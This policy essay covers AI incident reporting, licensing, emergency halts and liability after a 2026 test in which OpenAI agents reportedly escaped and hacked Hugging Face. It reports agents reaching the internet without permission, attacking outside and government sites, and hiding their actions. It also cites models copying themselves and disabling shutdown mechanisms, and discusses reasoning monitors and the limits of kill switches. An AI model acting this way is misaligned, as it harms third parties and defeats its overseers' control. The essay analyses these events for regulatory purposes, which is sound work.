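OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) gives the company's own chronology of its 2026 incidents. In late May, an internal team saw agents reaching the internet without permission. On July 5, after an outage, security staff opened an incident, but the leaders in charge did not know how significant the agents' actions were. They restarted the tests, and within a week the agents had broken into Hugging Face.

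ORX's *OpenAI agent autonomously conducts cyberattack at tech firm in testing* recounts that Hugging Face announced the intrusion on July 16 without knowing whose agents were responsible. OpenAI's own alarm went off on July 19, and the company connected it to the intrusion the next day. On July 21, OpenAI notified Hugging Face and disclosed the attack publicly, two days after the alarm but about eight weeks after its staff had seen the first signs.

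Probably no AI law required this disclosure. Nobody was injured, and Pho reported that SB 53 did not cover the hack. The deception clause arguably applied, since the UN panel found that the agents had tried to hide what they were doing. If it did, OpenAI's report was due by August 3. Such reports are confidential, so outsiders cannot tell whether OpenAI filed one.

It is also unclear whether European rules required OpenAI to report the July attack. The attack mainly involved an unreleased model, which the AI Act mostly does not cover, but agents running GPT-5.6 Sol also took part. OpenAI has signed the code, so it arguably owed the AI Office a report within five days. Moran's bill would have covered the attack much more clearly. The bill exempts some behaviour that a test is designed to elicit, but OpenAI was testing whether its models could hack assigned targets, and Hugging Face was not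 one of them. The Trump administration's task force has since asked developers to report incidents, but the request is not legally binding.

On July 31, ThaiCERT's *OpenAI Discloses Additional Details on AI Model Test Escape* (2026) noted that the incident had affected more organisations than OpenAI first reported. OpenAI has also said that Irregular, an outside testing firm, told it on July 29 about models that had reached the public internet during a test. On August 26 OpenAI published a 37-page report, and METR and Redwood Research, another research group, published 91 pages of their own, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026). By then, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026), Anthropic and Meta had admitted that their models had also hacked real systems in tests.

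On September 25, 66 days after its first disclosure, OpenAI said that its agents had also used US government websites in unexpected ways, taking public information from two Securities and Exchange Commission sites and from the Census Bureau. *OpenAI says its models engaged with US government websites* (Huamani and Burke, 2026) reports that Transluce, an independent research lab, had found some of the evidence on the open web and alerted OpenAI. Transluce also found that agents apparently from OpenAI had tried and failed to hack a Department of Education website. The department said it had found no sign of impact. Sam Altman conceded that OpenAI had "not been as fast as we would have liked" in disclosing incidents, according to *OpenAI systems go rogue and meddle with US state sites* (The Irish Times, 2026).

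Reading public web pages would hardly count as an incident under any of the four sets of rules, though the attempted hack would probably count under Moran's bill. Transluce found further activity on federal and state sites that it could not clearly attribute to OpenAI, and a developer's duty to report is of little use when nobody knows whose agent was involved.

A developer also cannot report an incident it has not noticed. OpenAI had software that reads a model's written reasoning for signs of misbehaviour, but did not run it on these tests. The company says the current version of the software would have alerted security staff more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. OpenAI now requires such monitoring for tests in which its most capable models can use software tools. SB 53 sets no minimum standard for such monitoring.

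### Why companies under-report, and what has helped elsewhere

A company that reports an incident risks fines, lawsuits and bad publicity that it would avoid if it stayed silent and no one found out. In 2023 OpenAI had a security breach and told its staff, but not the public or the FBI, according to a New York Times story summarised in CryptoSlate's *OpenAI did not reveal security breach in 2023*.

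Companies seem most inclined to hide the worst incidents. Eli Amir, Shai Levi and Tsafrir Livne (2018) compared cyberattacks that publicly traded American companies disclosed with attacks they withheld and outsiders later uncovered. Share prices fell by about 0.7% after the disclosed attacks and by 3.6% in the month when a withheld attack came to light. Investors may have been reacting partly to the concealment itself.

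Aviation has partly solved the problem of getting people to report safety incidents. In 1974, a TWA jet flew into a mountain near Washington, D.C., killing all 92 people aboard. Six weeks earlier, a United Airlines crew had nearly made the same mistake on the same approach. United warned its own pilots, but the warning never reached TWA. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) then set up a confidential reporting system. Pilots were reluctant to report their mistakes to the agency that could punish them, so since 1976 NASA has collected the reports and removed the names. A pilot who reports an unintentional violation within ten days can generally avoid a penalty.

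The system has received more than two million reports, and NASA uses them to warn airlines and the FAA about hazards. Nobody can say how many crashes it has prevented, because flying became safer for many other reasons. Reports achieve nothing if officials don't act on them. After an airliner and an army helicopter collided near Washington's Reagan National Airport in January 2025, killing 67 people, investigators found records of more than 15,000 occasions since late 2021 when planes and helicopters had come too close there.

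Moran's bill, like aviation's reporting system, offers protection in exchange for reports. Nobody could use a developer's report as evidence against that developer, although the government could still punish a failure to report, and victims could sue on evidence obtained independently. This should make reports more candid. But the bill also forbids governments from using the information "to regulate" the developer, except to prevent risks to public safety. If officials read that exception narrowly, they might learn of a dangerous practice from a report and be unable to write a rule against it. Anonymity would also protect AI companies less than it protects pilots, because there are so few AI companies.

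Evidence from cybersecurity supports notifying victims as well as officials. Sasha Romanosky, Rahul Telang and Alessandro Acquisti (2011) found that US state laws requiring companies to notify people whose data had leaked reduced identity theft from such breaches by about 6%. The effect is modest, but the AI incident rules do not require companies to notify victims. In 2022 Congress told critical infrastructure companies to report major cyberattacks to the federal government within 72 hours, once the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency had written the detailed rule, but the agency missed its October 2025 deadline. Moran's bill also depends on later regulations, which the Commerce Department would have only 180 days to write.

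### Protection for employees

SB 53 forbids frontier developers from punishing staff "responsible for assessing, managing, or addressing risk of critical safety incidents" who report a specific and substantial danger arising from a catastrophic risk. They can report to the attorney general, a federal authority or a manager. Large developers must also provide an anonymous internal channel, give the person who used it monthly updates and brief directors every quarter. If an employee sues and shows that the report contributed to a dismissal, the company must prove that it would have dismissed the employee anyway.

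LawAI identifies several gaps. Contractors get no protection, although companies often hire them to test models for safety. A danger to 49 people falls below the law's threshold. The state's fine for retaliation is at most $10,000, which is very little for a company with revenue above $500 million, though a successful lawsuit could cost it much more. Other employees are protected only when they report a violation of law. An OpenAI engineer who saw agents on the internet in May might have struggled to show either a violation or a catastrophic danger.

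The EU's AI Office opened an anonymous channel for whistleblowers in November 2025. Since August 2, 2026, the EU's whistleblower directive has protected people who report breaches of the AI Act, including contractors. In Congress, Senator Chuck Grassley's AI Whistleblower Protection Act, introduced in May 2025 and still pending, would also cover contractors and would protect warnings about a substantial and specific danger to public safety even if nobody had broken a law. Obernolte and Trahan's June draft protected only reports of violations of federal AI laws, and the Future of Privacy Forum notes that the draft left out California's anonymous internal channel.

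Former OpenAI employees Daniel Kokotajlo and Girish Sastry signed a September 2026 letter to the Senate from Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) and 19 other organisations. It accuses developers of not being fully open about cases in which they lost control of unreleased models. The letter mentions "multiple whistleblower accounts" but gives no details, so it is weak evidence about how reporting works inside any one company.

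OpenAI acknowledged weaknesses in how it had passed on early warnings, and has since set clearer rules on when staff must raise a concern and who can stop a test. Nothing in its account suggests that anyone silenced the team that saw the agents in May. Protection from retaliation would not have helped much if the problem was that the warning never reached the right people.

### Monitoring computing power

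Governments could also watch the computing power that developers use, which is hard to hide. An Nvidia H100 chip performs roughly 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second during training. A model at California's threshold therefore needs

10²⁶ ÷ (4 × 10¹⁴) = 2.5 × 10¹¹ chip-seconds,

or about 29,000 chips running for 100 days. A cloud provider would notice a customer that rented so many.

In January 2024 the Commerce Department proposed requiring American cloud providers to verify the identity of their foreign customers and to tell the department when one of them trained a large model that could help with cyberattacks. As of early December 2026, the department does not appear to have issued a final rule. California's vetoed SB 1047 would have required similar checks on customers who bought enough computing power to train a covered model.

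*Governing Through the Cloud* (Heim et al., 2024) argues that cloud providers can estimate how much computing a customer uses without reading its data. A customer could still evade these checks by splitting a training run between providers or buying its own chips. The checks would be most useful for finding developers that a government does not know about. They would not have revealed the OpenAI incidents, because it was already public knowledge that OpenAI was training large models.

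Other proposals would verify where chips are, mainly to enforce export controls. A trusted server sends a chip a message, the chip signs a reply with a secret key, and the server measures the delay. Signals in optical fibre travel about 200 kilometres per millisecond. If the round trip between a server in Singapore and a chip takes no more than 10 milliseconds, the chip is at most 1,000 kilometres away, which rules out mainland China. A smuggler can make the chip look farther away by delaying the reply, but cannot make it look closer without stealing the key.

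The Chip Security Act, introduced in Congress in May 2025, would require location verification on exported advanced chips within six months of becoming law. As of early December 2026, it does not appear to have passed. Nvidia said in December 2025 that it had built software that can show a chip's location, but customers choose whether to install it. Critics worry that a compulsory system would create a security weakness or drive foreign buyers to other suppliers. Chinese regulators summoned Nvidia in July 2025 over alleged "backdoors" in its H20 chip, but the company denied that the chip had any.

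## Licensing, recall and orders to stop

Reports, audits and monitoring help officials notice a dangerous model, but governments need other powers to keep it away from users. Under licensing, a developer may not release a model until the government approves it. A recall power lets officials withdraw a model already on the market. An emergency halt also stops a model in use, but officials can order it immediately, before an investigation is finished. Limits on development apply earliest, while a company is still training a model or using it to build the next one.

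Recalls and halts work well only for models that a company runs on its own servers, where it can cut off every user within hours.

### Recall in the European Union

Since August 2, 2026, the European Commission has had the power to take a general-purpose model off the EU market. It would normally start by demanding documents under Article 91 of the AI Act, then evaluate the model under Article 92 if the documents left doubts. Under Article 93, it can ask the developer to comply with its duties, to reduce a risk, or to restrict, withdraw or recall the model. Under the Act, these measures are requests, but a developer that ignores one can be fined.

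Suppose the AI Office finds that a chatbot on sale in Europe gives novices working instructions for growing a dangerous virus. Under the Act, the Office can open a "structured dialogue" with the developer, who might offer to install stronger filters. The Commission can make that promise legally binding and close the case. If the developer offers nothing useful, the Commission can demand that it withdraw the chatbot from the EU, though people elsewhere could still use it.

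Under Article 93, the Commission can demand risk reduction only after an evaluation has raised a "serious and substantiated concern" about a systemic risk. Oddly, it can demand a recall, a much harsher measure, whenever it considers one necessary and appropriate. EU law generally requires official measures to be proportionate, so a court would probably want strong evidence for a recall anyway. A developer can challenge the Commission in the EU's courts, but a lawsuit does not normally suspend the measure.

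As of early December 2026, the Commission does not appear to have restricted or recalled any model. It may have used its milder powers privately, since it can request information and hold dialogues without announcing them. The Act has no fast track for emergencies, though the Commission may skip the dialogue. South Korea's AI Basic Act gives the science ministry a simpler power, to order a company to stop or correct a violation.

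### Registration in China

Since August 2023, China has required companies to get clearance before they offer the public generative AI services that could influence public opinion or mobilise people. In practice, this includes most public chatbots. The company tests its own service and files the results with the local branch of the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), the national internet regulator. Officials then run their own tests. The Financial Times reported in 2024 that they put batches of questions to each model, many of them politically sensitive, and that one company needed months to pass. This is officially called registration, but it works as a licence because a company cannot lawfully launch a covered service without it.

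A technical standard shows what the review covers, listing 31 risks in five groups. The first group is content that violates "core socialist values", such as calls to overthrow the state. The others include discrimination, violations of business and personal rights, and inaccurate answers in sensitive fields such as medicine. The company must test the model on at least 1,000 questions, and at least 90% of the answers must be acceptable. The model must also refuse at least 95% of a sample of forbidden questions and no more than 5% of a sample of harmless ones.

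China's system mainly controls content. With a pass mark of 90%, a model can pass even if it gives 100 bad answers in 1,000. That may be tolerable for biased answers, but one accurate recipe for a nerve agent could be enough to kill many people. The 2024 version of the standard told companies to pay attention to models that might deceive people, copy themselves or help make malware and biological weapons, but it set no pass mark for these dangers.

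The CAC had registered 302 services by the end of 2024 and 611 by November 2025. By then local offices had also cleared 306 products built on already registered models. The rules exempt anything a company does not offer to the public in mainland China, including research and internal use. They also do not appear to stop a Chinese developer from publishing a model's weights for download abroad.

### How the United States stopped two models

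US law gives no official an express power to recall an AI model, so the Commerce Department used export controls against Anthropic's Mythos 5 and Fable 5 in June 2026. It ordered the company to cut off foreign nationals, including Anthropic's own non-citizen employees, according to Fortune (2026). Anthropic said it had no choice but to disable both models for everyone. Its less powerful models stayed available.

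The department later let specific trusted partners use the models, as the law firm Mayer Brown describes in *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026). After a review of the security concerns, it lifted the controls on June 30, 18 days after imposing them, according to Miller's *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions* (2026).

The department acted through an "is-informed" letter, which privately tells a company that it needs a licence for a particular export. Officials have used such letters fairly regularly to restrict sales of chips and chipmaking equipment to China, according to Just Security. Mayer Brown reports that the letter to Anthropic cited a 2018 statute that allows interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security, and an export regulation aimed at foreign military intelligence.

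Neither ground is likely to cover a chatbot. Customers of a hosted model receive its answers but not its weights, so Anthropic was arguably not exporting the model. Alan Rozenshtein, a law professor at the University of Minnesota, has raised the possibility that individual answers count as controlled technology. An essay on the Harvard Law Review blog replies that the letter imposed a licence requirement on the models themselves and did not identify which controlled items their answers might help someone make. No court appears to have ruled on the question.

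Critics also attacked the lack of procedure. On June 18, two Democrats and two Republicans in the House asked the department for the legal authority, technical evaluations and criteria behind its action (Office of Rep. Sam Liccardo, *Bipartisan Members of Congress Seek Transparency on Frontier AI Export Controls*, 2026). The R Street Institute's *The Fable Fiasco* equated the action with the mandatory preclearance that Trump's executive order had ruled out ten days earlier. Export controls are also poorly suited to this purpose because they restrict only foreigners. If Anthropic had been able to check every user's citizenship, Americans with bad intentions could have kept using both models.

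### Bills that require approval before release

Congress has considered a more formal system since at least 2025, when Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced the *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025*. The bill would forbid companies to deploy an advanced model unless they took part in a testing programme at the Energy Department. The department would then have 360 days to recommend a permanent system, which could include licensing. In *The Hawley-Blumenthal AI Risk Evaluation Act*, MIRI, a research institute that fears human extinction from AI, notes with approval that the options even included nationalisation.

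Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act, introduced on December 3, 2026, would require developers to get approval before releasing an advanced model. Hashim and colleagues call this a "full-on licensing regime" and say that it would in effect formalise what the Trump administration already does. Schiff presents it as "commonsense regulations" in a press release carried by Targeted News Service. In *With AI Rapidly Evolving, Congress Cannot Afford to Sit on its Hands* (Schiff, 2026), he had praised the idea of putting truly independent monitors inside AI companies.

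Under the MONITOR Act, independent verification organisations carry out the evaluations. If developers chose and paid these organisations, as under the July FRONTIER Act, the conflict of interest would be more dangerous than in an audit, because an unfavourable report could keep a product worth billions off the market.

The SAFE AI Act would avoid this problem by using government evaluators. Representatives Sara Jacobs, Celeste Maloy and Don Beyer published an outline on November 19 and have since released a discussion draft. According to Hashim and colleagues, the evaluators would work inside the companies. Models would have to meet government safety standards, and the Commerce Secretary could block a release that seemed unacceptably dangerous. Maloy, the only Republican of the three, said companies "ought to be able to show they've done their homework" (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, *Jacobs,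 Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation*, 2026).

The bill's most important advance on the other schemes is requiring tests before models are used internally, as well as before release. A licence for public release would not have covered the OpenAI agents that broke into Hugging Face. Evaluators on the premises might also notice things that a scheduled test misses. But evaluators who share an office with developers for years may come to see risks as the developers do, so the government would have to rotate them.

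Most of the SAFE AI Act would take effect only after 18 months. If the length of software tasks that AI can finish keeps doubling every four to seven months, models would be handling tasks 6 to 23 times longer by then. But the delay would give CAISI time to hire evaluators and write standards, and a licensing office would be of little use without them.

It also matters what happens if the government misses its deadline. OpenAI's blueprint for federal regulation would require CAISI to evaluate models before release, but CAISI could not block them, and a developer could release its model if CAISI did not finish in time. The Institute for Security and Technology objects that such a requirement would be only as strong as CAISI's staff and tools allow. Under a true licence, a late decision keeps the model off the market, so an understaffed agency can delay a developer's release. This gives companies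 a reason to lobby for a better-funded regulator, and perhaps for a more lenient one.

### Emergency halts

The AI Kill Switch Act is narrower. Representatives Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, introduced it on July 23, two days after OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face attack. The U.S. Congress' official record, *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026), describes the bill, H.R. 9917, as an amendment to the Homeland Security Act of 2002.

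The bill would require developers of the most powerful systems to maintain the technical ability to throttle, suspend or shut them down. The Secretary of Homeland Security, after consulting the Commerce Secretary and the director of national intelligence, could order a slowdown or shutdown of a system that can cause catastrophic harm, according to *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch* (2026), from the Office of Rep. Ted Lieu. Companies would also have to report incidents, according to Politico's *House AI ‘kill switch’ bill unveiled as OpenAI hack raises alarms* (2026). Later regulations would settle which technologies and companies the duty covers, so the duty would not apply in full on the day the bill became law, according to PolicyRisk's *AI Kill Switch Act*.

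Throttling is useful when abruptly shutting down a model could itself hurt people, as it could if a hospital relies on the model to schedule operations. Officials might instead reduce the risk by cutting off the model's internet access and leaving it otherwise running.

A capable model might interfere with the switch. Semafor's *US lawmakers propose AI kill switch bill* notes that developers and researchers have caught models trying to copy themselves, hide their motives and disable a shutdown mechanism. Some of these attempts took place in artificial tests, and a company can always cut the power to computers it controls. The greater weakness is that the switch cannot affect copies on other computers, which may exist because the model's weights are public or because a thief or the model itself copied them.

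Officials would also need to recognise an emergency. A Commerce Secretary with evaluators inside the company, as under the SAFE AI Act, would be much more likely to know when to act than a Homeland Security Secretary who relies on incident reports. The Act also includes an emergency power, which would take effect almost immediately. Jacobs describes it as a targeted authority for a "serious and immediate danger".

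Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026) says that Anthropic's confidential draft would let the government block a model only if there was a foreseeable, imminent risk of more than $1 billion in damage or more than 50 deaths or serious injuries. The risk would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model evading its developer's control. Anthropic called the proposals sensible and said it had been advocating them since June.

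Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, argues that the draft is much weaker than the FRONTIER Act and arguably makes it harder to stop a dangerous model than it is today. The word "imminent" supports this criticism. Suppose evaluators conclude that a model would let a skilled terrorist group make a pathogen after a year's work. The danger would be enormous, but a court might well decide that it was not imminent. A strict test is reasonable for a halt that an official can order overnight, but it makes less sense as the only ground for blocking a model, because the government could not block one over a grave risk until that risk was imminent.

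Another design leaves the decision to a judge. The Washington Examiner's *The uncomfortable truth behind AI debate* reports that under Obernolte and Trahan's June draft, a state or federal attorney general could ask a court to block the release of a model that a verifier had found too dangerous. This protects companies from arbitrary decisions by officials, but few judges can quickly assess evidence about a model's capabilities.

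### Limits on the pace of development

The SAFE AI Act would also let CAISI limit how fast companies develop AI. CAISI could require a company to set and obey "bounds on the rate of growth in capabilities" or on the inputs to development, such as computing power. It could also require the company to keep a specified level of human oversight. Hashim and colleagues conclude that CAISI could in effect ban fully automated AI research. It could, for example, require a person to approve each large training run that an AI agent proposes.

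Limits on inputs are easier to check than limits on capabilities, but they bind less tightly than they seem to. Suppose CAISI let a company increase its training compute no more than fourfold a year. If the compute required for a given level of performance also halves every eight months, as Epoch AI estimated in 2024, the company's effective compute grows each year by a factor of

4 × 2^(12/8) ≈ 11.

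CAISI would have to tighten the limit whenever developers found more efficient methods, and developers keep those methods secret.

Limits on capabilities need a measure that companies cannot easily game. In November 2026 Sam Altman and Greg Brockman of OpenAI called for standards to keep people in control as AI approaches superintelligence. The Next Web reported that their plan includes evolving limits on how far AI may exceed human ability, and that they suggested measuring this by perplexity, which reflects how well a model predicts text. Jared Kaplan of Anthropic replied in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (December 2026) that perplexity misses much of what makes models capable and is easy to game. He also warned that using it would push companies towards more reinforcement learning, which can make a model much better at tasks without improving its predictions of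 text.

Some kind of limit has broad support inside the industry. More than 1,300 employees of leading AI companies, including chief executives, signed a July statement called "Pacing the Frontier", according to the Office of Rep. Whitesides. It asked the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for deliberately pacing automated AI development. Representative George Whitesides's bill, the Self-Improving AI Monitoring Act, would only have CAISI track how well AI systems do research on their successors, but CAISI could hardly enforce a limit without such measurements.

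Other lawmakers want outright bans. In September, Senator Bernie Sanders proposed a bill to permanently ban artificial superintelligence and create a Cabinet department to police the industry (Barrett, 2026, *Sanders unveils bill to ban AI 'superintelligence'*). On December 7, California lawmakers introduced a package that would temporarily ban self-improving AI and require emergency shutdown plans (KTVU, 2026, *California senators introduce 'landmark' AI bills*). Any such ban needs a workable definition of what it prohibits. AI already writes most new code at the leading developers, so a moratorium on all use of AI in AI research would stop nearly all of their work, while one limited to research without any human involvement might stop very little.

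### The argument over licensing

The main argument for licensing is that some mistakes are irreversible, so fines and lawsuits come too late. ARI (2026), the September letter to the Senate from Americans for Responsible Innovation and its allies, calls for binding government safety standards and more examination of models before companies use them internally or release them. Kevin Hassett, director of the White House's National Economic Council, said in May that models should be released after "they've been proven safe, just like an FDA drug". In 2023, Sam Altman asked senators for a licensing agency.

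A simple calculation shows when a review is worth the delay. Suppose holding back a model for a month costs the public $1 billion in lost benefits, a catastrophe would cost $1 trillion, and the review would catch half of the models that would otherwise cause one. The review then pays for itself if the chance that this model would cause a catastrophe is greater than

$1 billion ÷ (0.5 × $1 trillion) = 0.2%.

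If the review would catch only one such model in 20, the chance has to be above 2%. These figures are invented, but they show how much the case for licensing depends on the regulator's ability to recognise a dangerous model.

Opponents doubt that any regulator has that ability. The opinion article in the Washington Examiner, which favours private verifiers, says that researchers can learn a lot by attacking a model but can't tell when they have tested it enough to call it safe. Supporters of licensing can reply that the burden of proof should fall on the company, and that nobody should release a model if nobody can tell whether it is safe. This is consistent, but it would turn licensing into a ban until the science improves. I think the reply is most convincing for open-weight models, because releasing an unsafe one can't be undone. For a hosted model, a government could accept weaker evidence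 before release if it had a reliable way to stop the model afterwards.

Licensing could also protect the largest companies from competition. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argued in *Licensing Is Neither Feasible Nor Effective for Addressing AI Risks* (2023) that it would concentrate the industry in a few companies. One reply is that a company able to spend hundreds of millions of dollars on training can afford a review, and that a high threshold for needing a licence would exempt everyone else. This reply addresses the fees better than the delay. Google has income from other products while it waits for a licence, but a start-up with one model may run out of money.

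Delay can lead to deaths as well as financial losses. In 1973 the economist Sam Peltzman estimated that the 1962 drug amendments had more than halved the number of new drugs reaching Americans. Introductions also fell in other countries, so the law probably does not explain the whole decline. With AI, a delay would also hold back defenders. New models helped to fix bugs in Firefox in April, and a three-month wait for a licence would have left those bugs in place for longer. Regulators could let defenders use a model while the review continues, as planned under the voluntary US framework, but someone would have to decide which hospitals and banks count as defenders.

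By 2025 Altman had changed position, telling another Senate committee that requiring government approval before release would be "disastrous" for America's lead in AI. The fear is that foreign rivals, especially Chinese ones, would overtake companies waiting for approval. China's experience weakens this argument, since its developers have become the strongest makers of open-weight models while registering their public services with the state. Five Democratic senators, including Schiff, added in the Office of Sen. Kirsten Gillibrand's *Senate AI Model Access Letter* (2026) that clear standards would strengthen national security by preserving incentives to build and use trusted American models. Neither reply addresses the fact that an American licence cannot stop anyone from downloading a dangerous Chinese model.

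Officials could also abuse a licensing power for political ends. Dario Amodei of Anthropic has argued, in a passage quoted by Rozenshtein, that the government should be able to block models that present unacceptable risks, but with protection against "political favoritism or arbitrary decisions". In February, after Anthropic refused to let the government use its models for domestic surveillance and autonomous weapons, Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using them and the Pentagon labelled the company a supply chain risk, according to the R Street Institute. The Center for American Progress suggests that Congress might have the power to override a restriction on a model, in addition to review by the courts. Courts would have to move faster than usual, since Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon was still before a federal appeals court when the export order arrived in June, and that order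 lasted only 18 days.

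## Fines and liability

If no official can block a model, the main deterrent to breaking the rules is that the developer might later owe a fine to a government, damages to the people it harmed, or both.

### Maximum fines

| Law or bill | Maximum fine | Who enforces it |
|---|---|---|
| SB 53 (California) | $1 million per violation | State attorney general |
| RAISE Act (New York) | $1 million for a first violation, $3 million for later ones | State attorney general |
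| EU AI Act, general-purpose models | 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is greater | European Commission |
| AI Basic Act (South Korea) | 30 million won, about $20,000 | Science ministry |
| June 2026 draft of the FRONTIER Act | $1 million per violation, with each day a separate violation | CAISI for audit duties; federal and state attorneys general can seek court orders |

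The American maximums used to be higher. Legislators cut SB 53's maximum fine from $10 million, according to the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee, and New York's original act allowed $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones. Illinois also allows up to $3 million for repeat violations, the Future of Privacy Forum notes. The Hawley-Blumenthal bill in Congress would instead set a minimum fine of $1 million for each day of a violation.

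The total fine depends heavily on how a court counts violations. The Future of Privacy Forum suggests that the federal draft may be more lenient than the state laws, because it would cap the fine for a continuing violation at $1 million a day, while a company could be fined for several violations of a state law on the same day. But the fine under the draft would grow for as long as the violation continued, whereas under SB 53 a company could argue that leaving a safeguard switched off for three months was a single violation.

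Bullock points out that the draft also has a gap. CAISI could penalise a developer for failing to hire an auditor or refusing to hand over records, but perhaps not for ignoring the auditor's recommendations.

Victims can't sue under SB 53, except for whistleblowers, who can sue over retaliation and recover their legal fees, according to Latham & Watkins' *California Assumes Role as Lead US Regulator of AI*.

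The European Commission can fine a company that deliberately or negligently breaks its duties under the AI Act, gives misleading answers to a request for information, refuses access to a model or ignores a demand to withdraw it. For companies with turnover below €500 million, the maximum fine is €15 million. A start-up with no sales could owe that much, although California would not count it as a large developer.

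South Korea's fine is very small. If a developer neglects its safety duties, the ministry must first order it to correct the violation, and can fine it only if it disobeys. The government also promised a grace period of at least a year before imposing any fines.

### When a fine deters

The economist Gary Becker set out the standard theory of deterrence in 1968. A company that cares only about money will break a rule if the gain, B, is larger than the expected penalty, which is the probability of being caught, p, times the fine, F. The fine therefore deters only if

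p × F > B.

OpenAI's revenue in 2025 was reportedly about $13 billion. The maximum fine for one violation of SB 53 equals roughly 40 minutes of that revenue. The European maximum, 3% of revenue, would be $390 million, or about 11 days' worth.

Suppose that OpenAI could release a new model a month early by skipping a test that its safety framework requires, and that the model would raise its revenue by 10%. OpenAI earned about $1.08 billion a month in 2025, so a month's delay would cost it about $108 million. California's fine could not deter the company even if it were certain to be caught, since the fine is less than 1% of the gain. The European fine would deter it if the chance of paying the maximum was above

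$108 million ÷ $390 million ≈ 28%.

The 10% is a guess, and the result is sensitive to it. If a month's delay made customers switch permanently to a rival, it could cost more than $390 million, and the European fine would be worth paying even if it were certain to be imposed. The Commission must also consider how serious a breach was and how long it lasted, so most fines should be well below the maximum. California also bases fines on severity, according to a California Legislature analysis of the bill.

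Companies also care about things other than fines. Anthropic's six-week delay in November, which no law required, probably cost the company far more than California could have fined it. A public finding that a company had broken its own safety plan would scare off some customers and investors and help anyone suing it. SB 53 may therefore deter companies more than its fines alone would, but mostly through publicity, which has less effect on a company with little reputation for safety to lose.

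### Enforcement so far

As of early December 2026, nobody appears to have paid a fine under any of the laws in the table. In February and again in September, the Midas Project accused OpenAI of breaking SB 53. The second time, it said OpenAI had committed to publishing risk assessments, including for loss of control, but had not done so for its latest models, according to Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI may have violated California's AI safety law with latest model releases*.

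When California sued OpenAI on November 16, it relied on much older laws. The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* cites in its caption the state's Unfair Competition Law, which prohibits unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices, and its public nuisance law. The state argues that the attack on Hugging Face was "entirely foreseeable" because OpenAI knew the models were dangerous and chose to test them in a flawed environment without proper oversight. It also accuses OpenAI of misleading the public about its safeguards. According to Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026), the state alleges that OpenAI admitted to investigators that it had lost control of agents in more than 80 incidents, but had publicly disclosed only 27.

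Boone (2026) reports in *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* that OpenAI said the suit appears to single it out over a problem every major lab has found. The company also said it has published detailed reports and strengthened its safeguards. The state disputes that OpenAI has been open, saying the company answered subpoenas with public information, blog posts and redacted messages.

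California wants up to $2,500 for each violation by each of two defendants, the OpenAI Foundation and OpenAI Group. If a court treated each of 80 incidents as one violation, the total would be at most

80 × 2 × $2,500 = $400,000.

If the court instead decided that OpenAI had misled a million Californian customers, and counted each one separately, the theoretical maximum would be $5 billion. California courts have accepted very large counts before. In 2022 an appeals court upheld about $302 million in penalties against Johnson & Johnson over its marketing of pelvic mesh, after the trial judge counted many thousands of misleading communications separately. The old law could therefore cost OpenAI far more than the new one written for AI. The state also wants the court to order changes in how OpenAI operates and to make it give up any profits from the alleged violations, though OpenAI was still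 losing money in 2025.

Other states have sued over ChatGPT's effects on its users. Florida sued OpenAI and Sam Altman in June for negligence, strict liability, misrepresentation and public nuisance, and is seeking up to $10,000 per violation, according to PPC Land's *Florida sues OpenAI and Sam Altman over ChatGPT public safety risks* (2026). In September it asked the judge to bar OpenAI from developing new models without outside oversight. OpenAI then said it had paused training its most capable models until it had more safeguards. Florida's motion was still pending in mid-November, according to Claims Journal's *OpenAI, Google, Anthropic Hit With Lawsuit Seeking Halt to Frontier AI Development* (2026). Eight more states sued in October. They want financial penalties and an order against self-improving models unless OpenAI can ensure the models are aligned with human values, which no court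 has much experience judging.

Federal and European officials are at an earlier stage. On October 14, the Federal Trade Commission demanded documents from OpenAI and Anthropic about safety incidents, and the EU's AI Office has sent both companies requests for information about agents that hacked outside organisations. Bot Mutiny's *Nonprofits Sue OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta to Freeze Frontier AI* (2026) reports both steps, citing Axios and Euronews, and adds that lawyers disagree about whether the AI Act applies to these incidents.

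### Suing for negligence

Fines go to the government, so a person or company harmed by an AI model must normally sue for damages. In the United States, the usual claim is negligence. The victim has to show that the developer owed them a duty of care, that it failed to take reasonable care, and that this failure caused the harm.

Under the test of reasonable care that Judge Learned Hand gave in 1947, a precaution is required if it costs less than the probability of the accident times the loss. OpenAI did not run its monitoring software on the tests that led to the Hugging Face attack. Doing so would presumably have been cheap, which would support a negligence case. Courts can require a precaution even when most of an industry omits it, which weakens OpenAI's point that every lab has the same problem. In 1932, Hand's court held the owners of two tugs liable for barges lost in a storm because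 the tugs had no working radios to receive weather warnings, even though most other tugs lacked them too.

Negligence law is poorly suited to some AI harms. The hospital supplier in the earlier hypothetical lost $20 million when a customer's AI agent broke into its network, but courts in many states reject negligence claims for purely financial losses between strangers. California's Supreme Court applied that rule in 2019 to businesses that lost trade during a months-long gas leak near Los Angeles. The supplier would have to argue that the agent had damaged its property and establish how much of the blame belonged to the customer. If the agent had disabled the logs, there might be little evidence of what happened.

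Proving causation is harder still when a criminal uses a model. If a terrorist group made a pathogen with a chatbot's help, the victims' families would have to show that the group would have failed without the chatbot. Researchers struggle to establish this even in controlled uplift studies. The developer would also argue that the terrorists, not the company, caused the deaths.

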